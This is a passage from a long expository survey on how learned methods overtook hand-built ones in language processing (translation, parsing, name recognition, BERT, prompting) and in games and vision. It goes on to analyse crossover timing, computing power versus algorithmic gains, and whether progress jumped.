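| 24 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |

When trained on the smallest amount of data, the neural system produced fluent sentences that were almost unrelated to the source text. When trained on the full collection of 386 million words, it scored 31.1, compared with 30.4 for the phrase-based system, which also had a much larger language model.

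Part of the problem was that researchers had used settings meant for large collections. In 2019 Rico Sennrich and Biao Zhang showed that a smaller, carefully adjusted network could match a phrase-based system with only about 100,000 words of German–English training text. Many of the world's languages lack even that much translated text.

### Large language models and rare languages

The strongest translation programs are now large language models, which learn mainly from ordinary text and only partly from translations. In *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) say that the era of these models has arrived but that translation is not solved. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general chatbot model, was best or joint best in nine of the task's 11 language pairs.

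In 2025 WMT compared 60 systems across 30 language pairs. Teams entered 36 of the systems, and the organisers collected the other 24 from language models and online translation services. Automatic measures favoured a system from the Chinese company Tencent, based on its model Hunyuan, which has only seven billion weights and extra training in translation. Human judges disagreed, as earlier judges had with BLEU's scores for Systran, and put Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro in the top group for most of the language pairs they assessed.

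Hunyuan is a language model, so "dedicated translation system" no longer means a separate kind of program. For the 2026 conference, the organisers provided a tutorial on training Hunyuan further, according to WMT (2026).

Results vary more outside the major languages. *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task* (2025) reports large differences between languages in a test of language models that covered 30 languages and included translation. Experiments in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* suggest that the usual choice of test languages makes the models look better at rare languages than they are. WMT's 2026 general translation task added translation from English into Ladin, Ligurian and Northern Sámi, among other languages (Kocmi, 2026, *WMT26 General MT shared task*).

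Rules are still used for some of these languages. Linguists in Norway built a translator from Northern Sámi to Norwegian with Apertium, free software for building transfer systems, which work much as Systran did. There was too little translated text for a system to learn from, but people could describe the grammar.

In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave several language models a grammar book of Kalamang, a word list and a few hundred translated sentences. Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers, in western New Guinea, and is almost absent from the internet. The best model scored 44.7 out of 100 for translation into English on a measure of overlapping letter sequences, and a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6.

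In 2024 Seth Aycock and colleagues separated the grammar book's explanations from its translated example sentences and found that the examples accounted for nearly all of the improvement, which had looked like a success for written rules. The explanations did help with other tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

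## Grammars and engineered features give way to pretrained language models

Systran began each translation by working out the grammar of the source sentence, a task called parsing. For decades most researchers assumed that any program dealing with the meaning of English would have to parse it first. Parsers that learned from annotated sentences overtook hand-written grammars in the mid-1990s, and about 20 years later neural networks that learned their own features overtook those parsers.

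### A grammar of four rules

A hand-written grammar lists the ways in which words and phrases can combine. These four rules cover some simple commands:

1. A command is "put", a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase.
2. A noun phrase can be "the" and a noun, such as "the block".
3. A noun phrase can also be a shorter noun phrase and a prepositional phrase, such as "the block in the box".
4. A prepositional phrase is a preposition and a noun phrase, such as "in the box".

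Church and Patil (1982), in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity*, discuss the sentence "Put the block in the box on the table". The four rules give it two parses. Rule 3 can join "the block" to "in the box", so that the block is already in the box and has to go on the table. It can also join "the box" to "on the table", so that the block has to go into a box that stands there. Adding "in the kitchen" makes five parses, and a fourth phrase makes 14. For n phrases the number is

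(2n)! / (n! × (n + 1)!)

which reaches 4,862 for nine phrases. The parser that Church and Patil used at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found exactly these numbers. Nothing in the rules shows which parse the speaker meant.

The grammar also cannot parse "Put it on the table", because no rule covers pronouns. A linguist can add such a rule, but as with Systran's rules, each addition can cause errors in sentences that the grammar already handled.

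Large grammars parsed poorly and were hard to build. Marcus (1994), in *New Trends in Natural Language Processing*, describes a 1990 test of the best American parsers on news agency sentences of 13 words or fewer. Most failed to find the correct parse for more than 60% of the sentences. Marcus doubted that more effort would help, because the parts of a grammar interact so much that a team cannot easily divide the work. Almost every large grammar came from one person working for years.

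The English Resource Grammar, which Stanford researchers had been developing since 1993, contained about 10,500 dictionary entries and 77 rules for combining phrases. Baldwin, Bender and colleagues (2004), in *Road-testing the English Resource Grammar over the British National Corpus*, ran it on 20,000 passages, mostly single sentences, of written British English:

- The grammar knew every word in 32% of them.
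- It found at least one parse for 57% of those.
- Of the ones it parsed, 83% had a correct parse among the results.

Together these figures mean the grammar handled about 15% of the sample. Its developers had built it for conversations about appointments and emails about online shopping, where it usually covered more than 80% of sentences. Much of the missing vocabulary would have been easy to add. Missing constructions, which caused 39% of the failures in sentences whose words the grammar knew, were harder to add because each one needed an analysis that fitted the existing rules. Sentences of 10 to 20 words also had 64 parses on average, so the grammar still needed a way to choose among them.

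### Parsers trained on the Penn Treebank

A treebank is a collection of sentences with their correct parses. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes how a team at the University of Pennsylvania made the best-known one, the Penn Treebank. By late 1992 it had 4.9 million words labelled with their parts of speech, including 2.9 million in parsed sentences.

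Programs drafted the annotations and people corrected them. For parts of speech, correcting took 20 minutes per 1,000 words, while labelling from scratch took 44 minutes and produced more disagreements. Fidditch, a hand-written parser, produced the draft parses. It left a phrase unattached when it could not determine where the phrase belonged, so the annotators mainly had to attach those phrases. At the annotators' typical speed of 750 words an hour, 2.9 million words take about 3,800 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person.

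The treebank was therefore expert knowledge stored as examples. Its designers chose the 36 parts of speech and 14 phrase labels and wrote guidelines for using them. An annotator had to decide which word "on the table" modified in one sentence, which is much easier than writing a rule that works for all sentences.

IBM had spent ten years developing a grammar for its computer manuals. In *Statistical Decision-Tree Models for Parsing*, Magerman (1995) trained a parser called SPATTER on 30,800 parsed sentences from the same manuals. On 1,473 new sentences, he counted how often all of a parser's phrases fitted within the boundaries of the correct parse. They did in 69% of sentences for IBM's grammar and 76% for SPATTER, which makes 1995 a good date for when learned parsers overtook hand-built grammars. IBM's grammar already used probabilities to choose among parses, so statistics alone cannot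 explain the difference.

SPATTER builds a parse through a series of small decisions. To find the part of speech of "bear", it might first check what the word is and then what kind of word comes before it. After "the", it gives "noun" a very high probability. Magerman supplied the possible checks on nearby words, tags and phrases, and training determined which ones to use and in what order. The probability of a whole parse is the product of the probabilities of its decisions, and the program searches for the most probable parse.

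Collins (1997), in *Three Generative, Lexicalised Models for Statistical Parsing*, labelled every phrase with its most important word, called the head. In "Last week Marks bought Brooks", the head of the sentence is "bought", and the parser estimates how likely "bought" is to have "Marks" on its left and "Brooks" on its right. Heads help with the example of the block and the box, because the parser can learn that "put" takes a phrase with "on" far more often than "box" does. People wrote the rules for finding heads and decided that the parser should consider whether a verb or comma stood between the head and the next phrase.

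Researchers compared parsers on articles from the *Wall Street Journal*, training on about 40,000 sentences and testing on 2,416. They measured precision and recall, as in object detection, and counted a phrase as correct if it had the right words and label:

| Parser | Year | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magerman | 1995 | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| Collins, first parser | 1996 | 85.7% | 85.3% |
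| Collins, second parser | 1997 | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| Charniak, in *A Maximum-Entropy-Inspired Parser* | 2000 | 89.5% on average | 89.5% on average |

Some of this progress came from linguistics. Collins designed his second parser to distinguish phrases that a verb requires, such as an object, from optional ones such as "last week", and this raised precision by 0.5 points and recall by 0.7. Modelling how words like "which" move to the front of a clause added information to the parses but did not make them more accurate.

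### Features and pipelines

Taggers, which label parts of speech, learned from annotated text in much the same way. Most were hidden Markov models, with the parts of speech as hidden states and the words as output. In "Can we can the can?", for example, a tagger had to label "can" first as an auxiliary verb, then as a main verb, then as a noun. By 1994 the best taggers labelled 95 to 97% of words correctly.

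Words missing from the training text were a serious problem, since about half the distinct words in a standard collection of American English occur only once. According to Marcus, a tagger with no special treatment for new words might get only 70 or 80% right. Designers therefore gave taggers clues such as a word's last three letters and whether it had a capital letter.

Name recognisers, which mark the people, companies and places in a text, used longer lists of such features. For "Brooks" in "Last week Marks bought Brooks", a typical system of the 2000s might use these:

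| Feature | Value |
|---|---|
| The word | Brooks |
| Previous word | bought |
| Part of speech, from a tagger | Proper noun |
| Previous part of speech | Past-tense verb |
| Capital letter inside a sentence | Yes |
| Last three letters | oks |
| On a list of surnames | Yes |
| On a list of companies | Yes |

Training gives each feature a weight for every possible answer. Suppose the only possible answers for "Brooks" are "company" and "person", and the weights of its features add up to 2.1 for "company" and 1.4 for "person". A common kind of model then gives "company" a probability of e^2.1 / (e^2.1 + e^1.4), or 0.67. The program learned the weights, but people had to think of the features, and they improved their systems largely by thinking of more features.

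Two of the features in the table come from another program. Language systems were usually pipelines, in which a tagger fed a parser, and the parser fed a program that identified who did what to whom. Mistakes accumulated. If a tagger gets 97% of words right and its errors are independent, it labels every word correctly in only 54% of 20-word sentences. Many of these errors were harmless, such as confusing two kinds of noun, but later programs usually could not correct the serious ones.

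### Word vectors

In 2011 Ronan Collobert and colleagues tried to avoid most of this work in *Natural Language Processing (Almost) from Scratch*. Their neural network received only the words and their capitalization. It represented each word as a vector of 50 numbers and learned these numbers along with its other weights.

The team first trained the vectors on 852 million words of unlabelled text from Wikipedia and Reuters. The network saw real passages of 11 words and copies with a random word in the middle, and learned to give the real ones higher scores. Words that fit the same contexts, such as "bought" and "sold", end up with similar vectors, so what the network learns about one also helps with the other. These are the results for name recognition, measured by F1, an average of precision and recall that is low if either is low:

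| System | F1 |
|---|---|
| Best system with engineered features | 89.3 |
| Network, no unlabelled text | 81.5 |
| Network, vectors trained on unlabelled text | 88.7 |
| The same, with a list of known names | 89.6 |

Training on unlabelled text gave the network most of the benefit of engineered features, but it still needed a hand-made list to take the lead. It scored almost four points below the best system at identifying who did what to whom; that system used the parsers by Collins and Charniak.

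Word vectors became a standard input after 2013, when researchers at Google released word2vec, a much faster way to train them. But in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015), Christopher Manning still described the gains in language as modest compared with those in speech and vision, where neural networks had cut errors by 25 or 50%.

Each word had only one of these vectors, so "bear" the animal and "bear" the verb had to share it. ELMo, which Matthew Peters and colleagues presented in early 2018, calculates a word's vector from the whole sentence. It uses two recurrent networks, one trained to predict the next word of ordinary text and the other the previous word. Adding ELMo to existing systems cut their errors by 6 to 20% on six tasks.

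Parsing improved too. Nikita Kitaev and Dan Klein's 2018 neural parser scored 93.6 (F1) on the *Wall Street Journal* test when trained only on the treebank, four points more than Charniak's. With ELMo it scored 95.1, so pretraining on ordinary text removed about a quarter of the remaining errors.

### BERT and the results of 2018

With ELMo, developers still had to build a separate system for each task. In June 2018, OpenAI pretrained a whole transformer, GPT, to predict the next word, then added a small output layer and continued training the model on each task, a step known as fine-tuning. Google's BERT followed in October and used the words on both sides of each word, rather than only those to the left as GPT did.

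BERT learned by filling in missing words. In each passage, the training program picks 15% of the words or word fragments at random. It replaces most of these with a blank marker, swaps some for random words and leaves the rest unchanged, and the network has to predict the originals. If the missing word in "Last week Marks ___ Brooks" is "bought" and the network gives it a probability of 0.2, the error is −ln 0.2 = 1.61. The error falls to 0.22 if the probability rises to 0.8. To predict well, the network has to learn that the gap needs a verb and that one company can buy another. BERT trained on 3.3 billion words of unlabeled text from books and Wikipedia.

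GLUE is a set of nine English tests, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. SQuAD asks a program to find the answer to a question in a passage from Wikipedia. Jacob Devlin and colleagues reported these results for the larger version of BERT, which had 340 million weights:

| Test | Best before GPT | GPT | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, average of eight tests | 74.0 | 75.1 | 82.1 |
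| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical (part of GLUE) | 35.0 | 45.4 | 60.5 |
| SQuAD, several systems combined | 91.7 | – | 93.2 |

People score 91.2 on SQuAD. A smaller BERT, about the size of GPT, averaged 79.6 on GLUE, so most of BERT's lead over GPT did not depend on its larger size. But the smaller BERT had also trained on more text than GPT, so learning from the context on both sides of a word may not explain the whole difference.

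### Looking for grammar inside the networks

BERT was trained without labels for subjects or noun phrases, so researchers tested whether it had learned them anyway. In a probing study, they freeze the network and train a small program, the probe, to predict some property of the text from the network's vectors.

John Hewitt and Manning looked for whole parses in 2019. They used dependency parses, which link every word to the word it depends on. In "Marks bought Brooks", both names link to "bought", so they are two links apart. The probe learns a matrix B that makes

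‖B(x − y)‖²

as close as possible to the number of links between two words with vectors x and y. The shortest distances then show which words to link. This recovered 82.5% of the treebank's links from BERT, compared with 59.8% from a network that had not learned to use context and 48.9% from simply linking neighbouring words. Kevin Clark and colleagues found one attention unit in BERT that picked out the verb for a direct object 86.8% of the time.

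Such results show that the vectors contain grammatical information, but a high score may come partly from the probe, which itself learns from labelled examples. Hewitt and Percy Liang gave every word an arbitrary label and found that a flexible probe could learn these labels with more than 90% accuracy.

The network may also contain information that it does not use. Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed information about grammatical properties from BERT's vectors and measured how much its word predictions suffered. How easily a probe could read a property did not reliably indicate how much BERT relied on it. In 2021 Koustuv Sinha and colleagues pretrained similar networks on sentences with the words shuffled. After fine-tuning on normal text, these networks did nearly as well as normally pretrained ones on most GLUE tests, though much worse at judging grammar. Good scores on most GLUE tests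 are therefore weak evidence that a network has learned grammar.

### One model for many tasks

Fine-tuning still required labelled examples and produced a separate copy of the network for each task. With prompting, the user describes the task in words, often with a few solved examples, and the model continues the text without any change to its weights.

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) made this practical for many tasks. On SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE, it scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task in the prompt. A fine-tuned BERT scored 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. Developers then trained language models on large collections of tasks written as instructions, which also made them better at tasks outside those collections.

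Prompting removed the need for most pipelines. A user can ask a model which companies bought which others without first running a tagger, a parser and a name recogniser. But GPT-3 was not yet the most accurate way to recognise names. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists an F1 of 90.0 for GPT-3 on a standard collection of news articles, against 91.7 for a fine-tuned BERT. On biomedical texts, where one name can contain another, GPT-3 scored 64.1, while the trained systems scored 80 or more.

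### Parsing in 2025 and 2026

In *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval*, GPT-4o linked only 12.4% of words correctly when given no examples, compared with 91.3% for the Stanford Parser. The paper takes this as a reason to use grammars, but the Stanford Parser learned from a treebank, so the test supports trained parsers rather than written rules.

Newer models do far better. Abo Mokh, Adel and colleagues (2026), in *A Parallel Multi-Dialect Arabic Dependency Treebank*, tested parsers on standard Arabic and the dialects of five cities. The scores are the percentages of words with both the right link and the right grammatical relation. The first two columns come from the sentences used to choose the settings:

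| System | No examples | Ten examples | Ten examples, final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 72.0% | 87.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.0% | 85.1% | 83.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 24.6% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

A trained parser scored 87.5% on the final test, ahead of all of them. It did better than Gemini on every variety except the Tunis one. It may have had a small advantage, because people made the correct parses by revising drafts from a similar parser.

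Both approaches relied on pretraining and on annotated sentences. The trained parser was an Arabic version of BERT with a parsing layer on top, and the general models were given the ten most similar sentences from the new treebank as examples. Adding that treebank to the parser's training data raised its score on the dialects from 82.0% to 89.0%. Expert annotation was still valuable 30 years after Magerman's experiment, especially for dialects that earlier treebanks did not cover.

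General models can also learn from a treebank through fine-tuning. *Step-by-step Instructions and a Simple Tabular Output Format Improve the Dependency Parsing Accuracy of LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuned language models matched or beat UDPipe 2.0, a widely used trained parser. The models label the parts of speech first and then find the links between words, as the old pipelines did.

### Extracting information: accuracy, cost and reliability

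Large models now often lead in accuracy when they have training examples. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) compares systems that mark 113 kinds of information in medical case reports. All eight fine-tuned language models with at least 13 billion weights beat both BERT systems, provided they had enough room to write out their answers. Without fine-tuning, the large models had low accuracy. Models specialised in medicine had no consistent advantage over general ones.

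Written rules are used here to control the output. A schema is a small formal grammar that forces a model to answer in a format other software can read. In the Japanese tests, imposing a schema changed most models' F1 scores by less than 1.5 points in either direction, so it made the answers easier to process but not much more accurate.

Small models run much faster than large ones. In *Cross-lingual Relation Extraction with Large Language Models* (2026), programs had to identify how two things in a sentence were related. A fine-tuned Gemma model with 31 billion weights beat the best small network by 0.5 percentage points in English and 0.8 in Romanian. But it took about three and a half hours to process 5,381 examples on a graphics processor, while the small networks took one or two seconds.

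Small networks can also be more accurate on noisy text. *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition* (2026) tests models that could run on a user's device, including a Qwen model with four billion weights and GLiNER-large, a name recogniser about a ninth of that size. On clean news text, the Qwen model scored 75.3 and GLiNER-large 73.9, a difference well within the margin of error. On noisy text with unfamiliar names, GLiNER-large led by 59.9 to 50.6, and it never produced an answer in an invalid format.

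Some researchers have put grammar back into language models. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) compares models with a billion weights, including some trained to produce parse trees along with the text. The best model with trees averaged 55.9% on 11 general tests, 2.7 points more than an ordinary model. A model that produced meaningless pause symbols instead of trees did almost exactly as well, so the gain on general tasks may have come from the extra computation. On grammar tests, however, the models with trees scored about two points higher than the ordinary one.

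## How fast the crossovers were and what shape they had

Learned parsers overtook hand-written grammars within a few years, but convolutional networks took more than two decades to overtake engineered features in vision. The table below compares the changes described so far. The year of the first serious trial is when somebody first built a working system of the new kind for the task. The crossover is again the first win over the best system of the older kind, and a method is the norm once most leading systems use it.

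| Change | First serious trial | Crossover | Norm | Margin near the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: full-width for selective search | 1966 | 1973 | Late 1980s | Small; a selective program tied for first in 1980 |
| Speech: hidden Markov models for phonetic rules | 1974 | About 1986 | About 1990 | No shared test |
| Backgammon: learned for hand-written evaluation | 1989 | 1991 | Mid-1990s | Roughly 0.1 points per game, by an expert's estimates |
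| Parsing: learned parsers for written grammars | 1992 | 1995 | About 2000 | 76% of sentences against 69% |
| Translation: statistics for rules | About 1989 | 2005 | 2007 | 0.51 BLEU against 0.11 (Arabic), which overstates the lead |
| Go: tree search with playouts for patterns and rules | 1993 | 2006 | By 2013 | 80% of games on the small board |
| Speech: deep networks for Gaussian mixtures | About 1990 | 2009 | 2012 | About 1 point of phoneme error; 7.5 points of word error by 2012 |
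| Vision: learned for engineered features | 1989 | 2012 | 2014 | 16.4% error against 26.2% |
| Go: neural networks for playouts and patterns | By 1995 | 2015 | About 2018 | 494 of 495 games |
| Translation: neural networks for statistics | 2014 | 2016 | 2017 | 24.7 BLEU against 22.1 |
| Chess: learned for hand-written evaluation | About 1996 | 2017 | 2020 | 100 Elo points, or 52 in a fairer match |

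Many of these dates are judgements. The 1992 date for parsing, for example, comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), which lists a reported accuracy of 90% for a parser from that year. Results from different texts are not comparable, so that figure does not show that learned parsers were already ahead. In speech after 1990, neural translation and the second change in Go, the systems that were overtaken already relied heavily on search or learning.

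### A long wait and a quick change

The median time from first trial to crossover was about 13 years, with a range of two to 23. Adoption was usually much faster after that. In nine of the eleven cases, the new method became the norm within about five years of the crossover.

For most of the time before each crossover, the general method was worse. Gobble played Go at about 25 kyu in 1993, when hand-built programs were much stronger. The best commercial translation program still beat IBM's Candide in 1994, five years after IBM began its statistical work. Anyone who needed a good system within a year or two had sound reasons to choose a hand-built one, although researchers' reluctance to switch may have added to some of the delays.

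Chess search was the slowest to change after its crossover. Chaos, a selective program, still tied for first place in the world championship seven years after Chess 4.0 appeared.

Backgammon, parsing and neural translation had the shortest waits, of two or three years, but all three borrowed methods developed for other tasks. If the count starts with learned evaluation in Samuel's 1959 checkers program, backgammon's wait becomes 32 years. That longer wait makes the short cases easier to reconcile with Brooks's claim, in *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, that every new technology takes decades of sustained work to become practical. His example is the steam engine, which pumped water out of mines for more than 50 years before a separate condenser made it efficient enough for general use.

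### How the definition moves the dates

The date when learned evaluation overtook hand-written evaluation in chess could be 2017, 2019 or 2020, depending on the test required. In 2017 AlphaZero beat Stockfish in DeepMind's own match, in 2019 Leela won a public final, and in 2020 Stockfish's developers compared the two kinds of evaluation using the same search and hardware.

The date of a crossover depends on the task. Statistical translation led for Arabic and Chinese in 2005, but rule-based programs were still among the best for English to German in 2009. In vision, a system using learned features won ImageNet's classification task in 2012, but a system based on engineered colour descriptors won the detection task a year later.

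The gap between overtaking hand-built programs and beating human professionals was longest in Go. Tree search overtook the hand-built programs in 2006 on the small board and in 2007 on the full one, but no program beat a professional on the full board without a handicap until 2015. Sutton's figure of about 20 years between chess and Go is the time between two famous human defeats.

The point at which programs overtook people can also be dated in more than one way. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of technical progress, puts the first chess program at a beginner's rating of about 800 in 1957. A program's rating first exceeded the highest human rating in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and Kasparov's best was 2851. The crossing took 49 years, or 40 if it ended with Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997.

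Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance, from some time before 1987 to 2017, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). ImageNet programs went from an untrained person's accuracy to a trained person's in three years, from 2012 to 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). But the untrained level is the median score of just five people, 81%, and the trained level is the score of the better of two trained annotators, about 95%. That range is much narrower than the one between a beginner and a world champion at chess, so the three years do not show that progress in vision was more than ten times as fast as in Go.

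### Computing power and playing strength

If the general methods had to wait for faster computers, playing strength should follow computing power closely. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) tested this with records of chess and Go programs. (The lead author is Neil Thompson of MIT, not Ken Thompson, who built Belle.) The paper measured computing power in positions examined per second for chess and arithmetic operations per second for Go. It calculated the Go ratings from games against people, allowing for handicaps.

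| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31 | 104 |
| Elo gain per tenfold increase in computing | 242 | 246 |
| Share of the variation in ratings explained | 88% | 49% |
| Average growth in computing per year | 38% | 95% |

At 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power, each doubling adds about 73 points (242 × log₁₀ 2). Each equal gain in strength therefore requires multiplying computing power by the same factor. The Deep Blue team had planned its hardware using a similar estimate of 200 points per tenfold increase.

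The step from Deep Thought to Deep Blue is a useful check. Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions per second and Deep Blue 126 million, which is 180 times as many. The slope predicts a gain of

242 × log₁₀ 180 = 242 × 2.255 = 546 points

Deep Thought's results against people in the late 1980s gave it a rating of about 2550 on the American scale. Kasparov was rated about 2800 in 1997, and Deep Blue's score of 3½ out of 6 against him corresponds to a rating about 60 points higher, or roughly 2860. The estimated gain is therefore about 310 points, well short of the prediction. The team also added a great deal of chess knowledge after Deep Thought, so hardware alone probably contributed less than 310 points.

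However, this doesn't refute the trend. Individual programs typically lie about 180 points from the fitted line, so the predicted difference between two programs is typically wrong by about 180 × √2, or 255 points. Six games are also far too few to estimate Deep Blue's rating precisely.

The formula fits AlphaZero poorly. AlphaZero examined a thousandth as many positions per second as Stockfish, so the slope predicts a deficit of 726 points, yet it won their longer match by a margin equivalent to a 52-point advantage. AlphaZero used far more computation on each position, and positions per second is a reasonable measure of computing power only for programs that evaluate positions in similar ways.

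### Why the correlation cannot divide the credit

Computers and programs improved over the same decades, so a simple correlation with computing power also includes the effect of better programs and anything else that improved steadily. The 88% share therefore does not establish that better ideas contributed only 12%, although Thompson and colleagues describe the result that way.

Suppose a tenfold increase in computing power by itself adds only 120 rating points. Computing power for chess grew by about 0.14 powers of ten per year, so hardware would add 0.14 × 120, or about 17 points a year. If better ideas added another 17, ratings would rise by 34 points a year, or about 240 in the seven years that computing power takes to grow tenfold. A graph of ratings against computing power would then show a slope of 240 points per tenfold increase and an almost perfect fit, although hardware had caused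 only half the gain.

*A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, attributes the programs' improvement partly to faster processors and partly to the growing number of programmers who worked on the problem full time from about 1990.

One remedy is to compare changes instead of levels, to see whether ratings rise most when computing power does. In Go the relationship holds, at 209 points per tenfold increase in computing power. In chess the estimate falls to 93 points with a standard error of 55, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. This test may be too strict, because programmers often need time to make good use of a new machine.

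Thompson and colleagues base their argument that computing power caused progress mainly on engineers' experiments and the large sums people paid for faster machines. These are good reasons to believe that computing power helps, but they do not establish how much of the progress it caused. They also say their estimates implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power.

### New programs on old computers

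Changing either the hardware or the algorithms while keeping the other fixed is a direct way to separate their effects. Grace collected evidence of this kind in her review of six areas, including games, factoring and machine learning, and concluded that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Algorithms would then account for between a third and a half of the total gain.

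In chess, the best program of 2013 was 256 rating points stronger than the best of 2006, Rybka 1.1, when both ran on the same number of processors. That is about 37 points a year from software alone. In 2008, a Swedish rating group moved its tests to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and the average program gained 120 points. In Go, a program had roughly a 65% chance of beating a copy of itself with half the computing power, though each further doubling helped less.

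Other experiments have paired programs with computers from a much more distant time. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program would have reached Kasparov's level on a single ordinary processor from 1994, three years before Deep Blue did so with 480 special-purpose chips. The estimate comes from having Stockfish 8 play copies of itself with less and less time, then matching its speed to that of old computers. Old programs also become much stronger on modern machines.

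Such an experiment doesn't show that Deep Blue's hardware was unnecessary, because nobody had Stockfish in 1994. Stockfish's developers had used modern computers to test thousands of changes over millions of games, so much of what looks like better software came from earlier computation.

The two kinds of improvement also affect each other, so even a complete set of experiments can give more than one answer. Suppose the ratings were as follows:

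| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2000 | 2500 |
| New program | 2400 | 3200 |

If the computer changes first, it adds 500 points and the program then adds 700. If the program changes first, it adds 400 and the computer then adds 800. A method called Shapley values averages each contribution over the possible orders, which gives 650 points to the computer and 550 to the program.

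The research group Epoch AI applied this method to about a hundred image-recognition models and attributed roughly 45% of the progress on ImageNet to more computing, 45% to better algorithms and 10% to more data. Another common measure is how much less computing a newer method needs to match an older one's accuracy, but Epoch AI found that such estimates can vary about tenfold depending on the accuracy chosen. An older network can reach a low accuracy with a little more computing, but it may be unable to reach a high accuracy however much computing it uses.

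### Gains that appear only at large scale

Language models give the clearest evidence that ideas and computing power are hard to separate. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this factor came from.

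They first removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more computing it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gave an expected saving of a factor of 21.7 over an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that researchers widely used before transformers. The measured factor was only 7.9, because the improvements partly overlapped. Even including published estimates for changes they did not test, they could account for less than a factor of 100 at small scale.

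They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with computing, from a factor of about 8 at a modest level of performance to 29 at a better one. Extending the trend to 2017 computing budgets gives a factor of 77. For 2023, the move from LSTMs to an early style of transformer gives a factor of 352. Dividing computing better between larger models and more training text adds a factor of 3.7, and the remaining improvements add about 2.6. Multiplied together, these factors give about 3,360. The earlier estimate is still 6.5 times larger.

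These are long extrapolations. The largest model in the scaling tests had 29 million weights, and a small error in the LSTM's trend would change the result for 2023 considerably. But in two of the earlier cases, Deep Speech and the vision transformer, the new design also overtook older ones only when it had much more training data.

This helps explain the long waits in the table. Small trials of a general method can measure its value at the time quite accurately but badly underestimate its value on later computers. This also means that a question such as "Was it the transformer or the computing power?" may have no general answer, because most of the transformer's advantage depends on the computing power.

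### Did progress jump?

A quick change of method might mean that performance also jumped. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend a result arrives. If a quantity has grown by two units a year and then rises by 200 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. AI Impacts looks mainly for jumps of at least ten years.

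It found none in chess. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* covers the best program on the Swedish rating list at the end of each year from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress, and part of it came from the new test computers. However, the data start after full-width search had taken over and end before Stockfish adopted a neural network, so they miss both changes of method. Stockfish's new evaluation gained 93 rating points in its first official tests. Grace found that chess programs gained 50 points a year over four decades, so this was about two years of progress.

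AlexNet's result in 2012 was a larger jump, but still less than ten years' worth of progress. The best error rate on ImageNet fell by 2.4 percentage points from 2010 to 2011, then by 9.4 points the next year. At the earlier rate, that second drop would have taken nearly four years, so AlexNet was about three years early.

Percentage points may be the wrong unit, since reducing the error rate from 50% to 49% is much easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* therefore repeats the calculation with the logarithm of the error rate, which gives four years, and with the reciprocal of the error rate, which gives six. All three figures depend on a trend based on only two earlier results.

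AI Impacts' case studies do not include Go, but other figures allow a rough estimate of how far AlphaGo jumped ahead. According to Grace, Go programs had improved by about one handicap stone a year for three decades. In 2015 AlphaGo, running on one computer, gave Crazy Stone four stones and still won 77% of the games, so it was more than four years ahead. On DeepMind's rating scale it led by 961 Elo points. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs gained an average of 84 points a year, which would make the lead 11 years, although the two rating scales are not the same. AlphaGo is the only system here that might count as a ten-year jump, and whether it does depends on the scale.

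Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that AlphaGo won a decade before many experts thought possible. This does not by itself show that progress jumped, because experts can also be ten years wrong about a trend without a sudden jump.

### How steady progress produces a sudden switch

Performance does not have to jump for a method to take over quickly. Suppose a hand-built program starts at 2000 Elo points and gains 20 a year, while a learned program starts at 1400 and gains 60:

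| Year | Hand-built | Learned | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2000 | 1400 | 2000 |
| 10 | 2200 | 2000 | 2200 |
| 15 | 2300 | 2300 | 2300 |
| 20 | 2400 | 2600 | 2600 |

For 15 years, anyone who wants the strongest program should choose the hand-built one. Two years before the crossover, the learned program would score 39% against it, and two years afterwards 61%. At the crossover, the best available rating starts to rise by 60 points a year instead of 20, without a jump. But everyone who wants the best program has a reason to switch at about the same time, and competitions and shared code speed up the switch.

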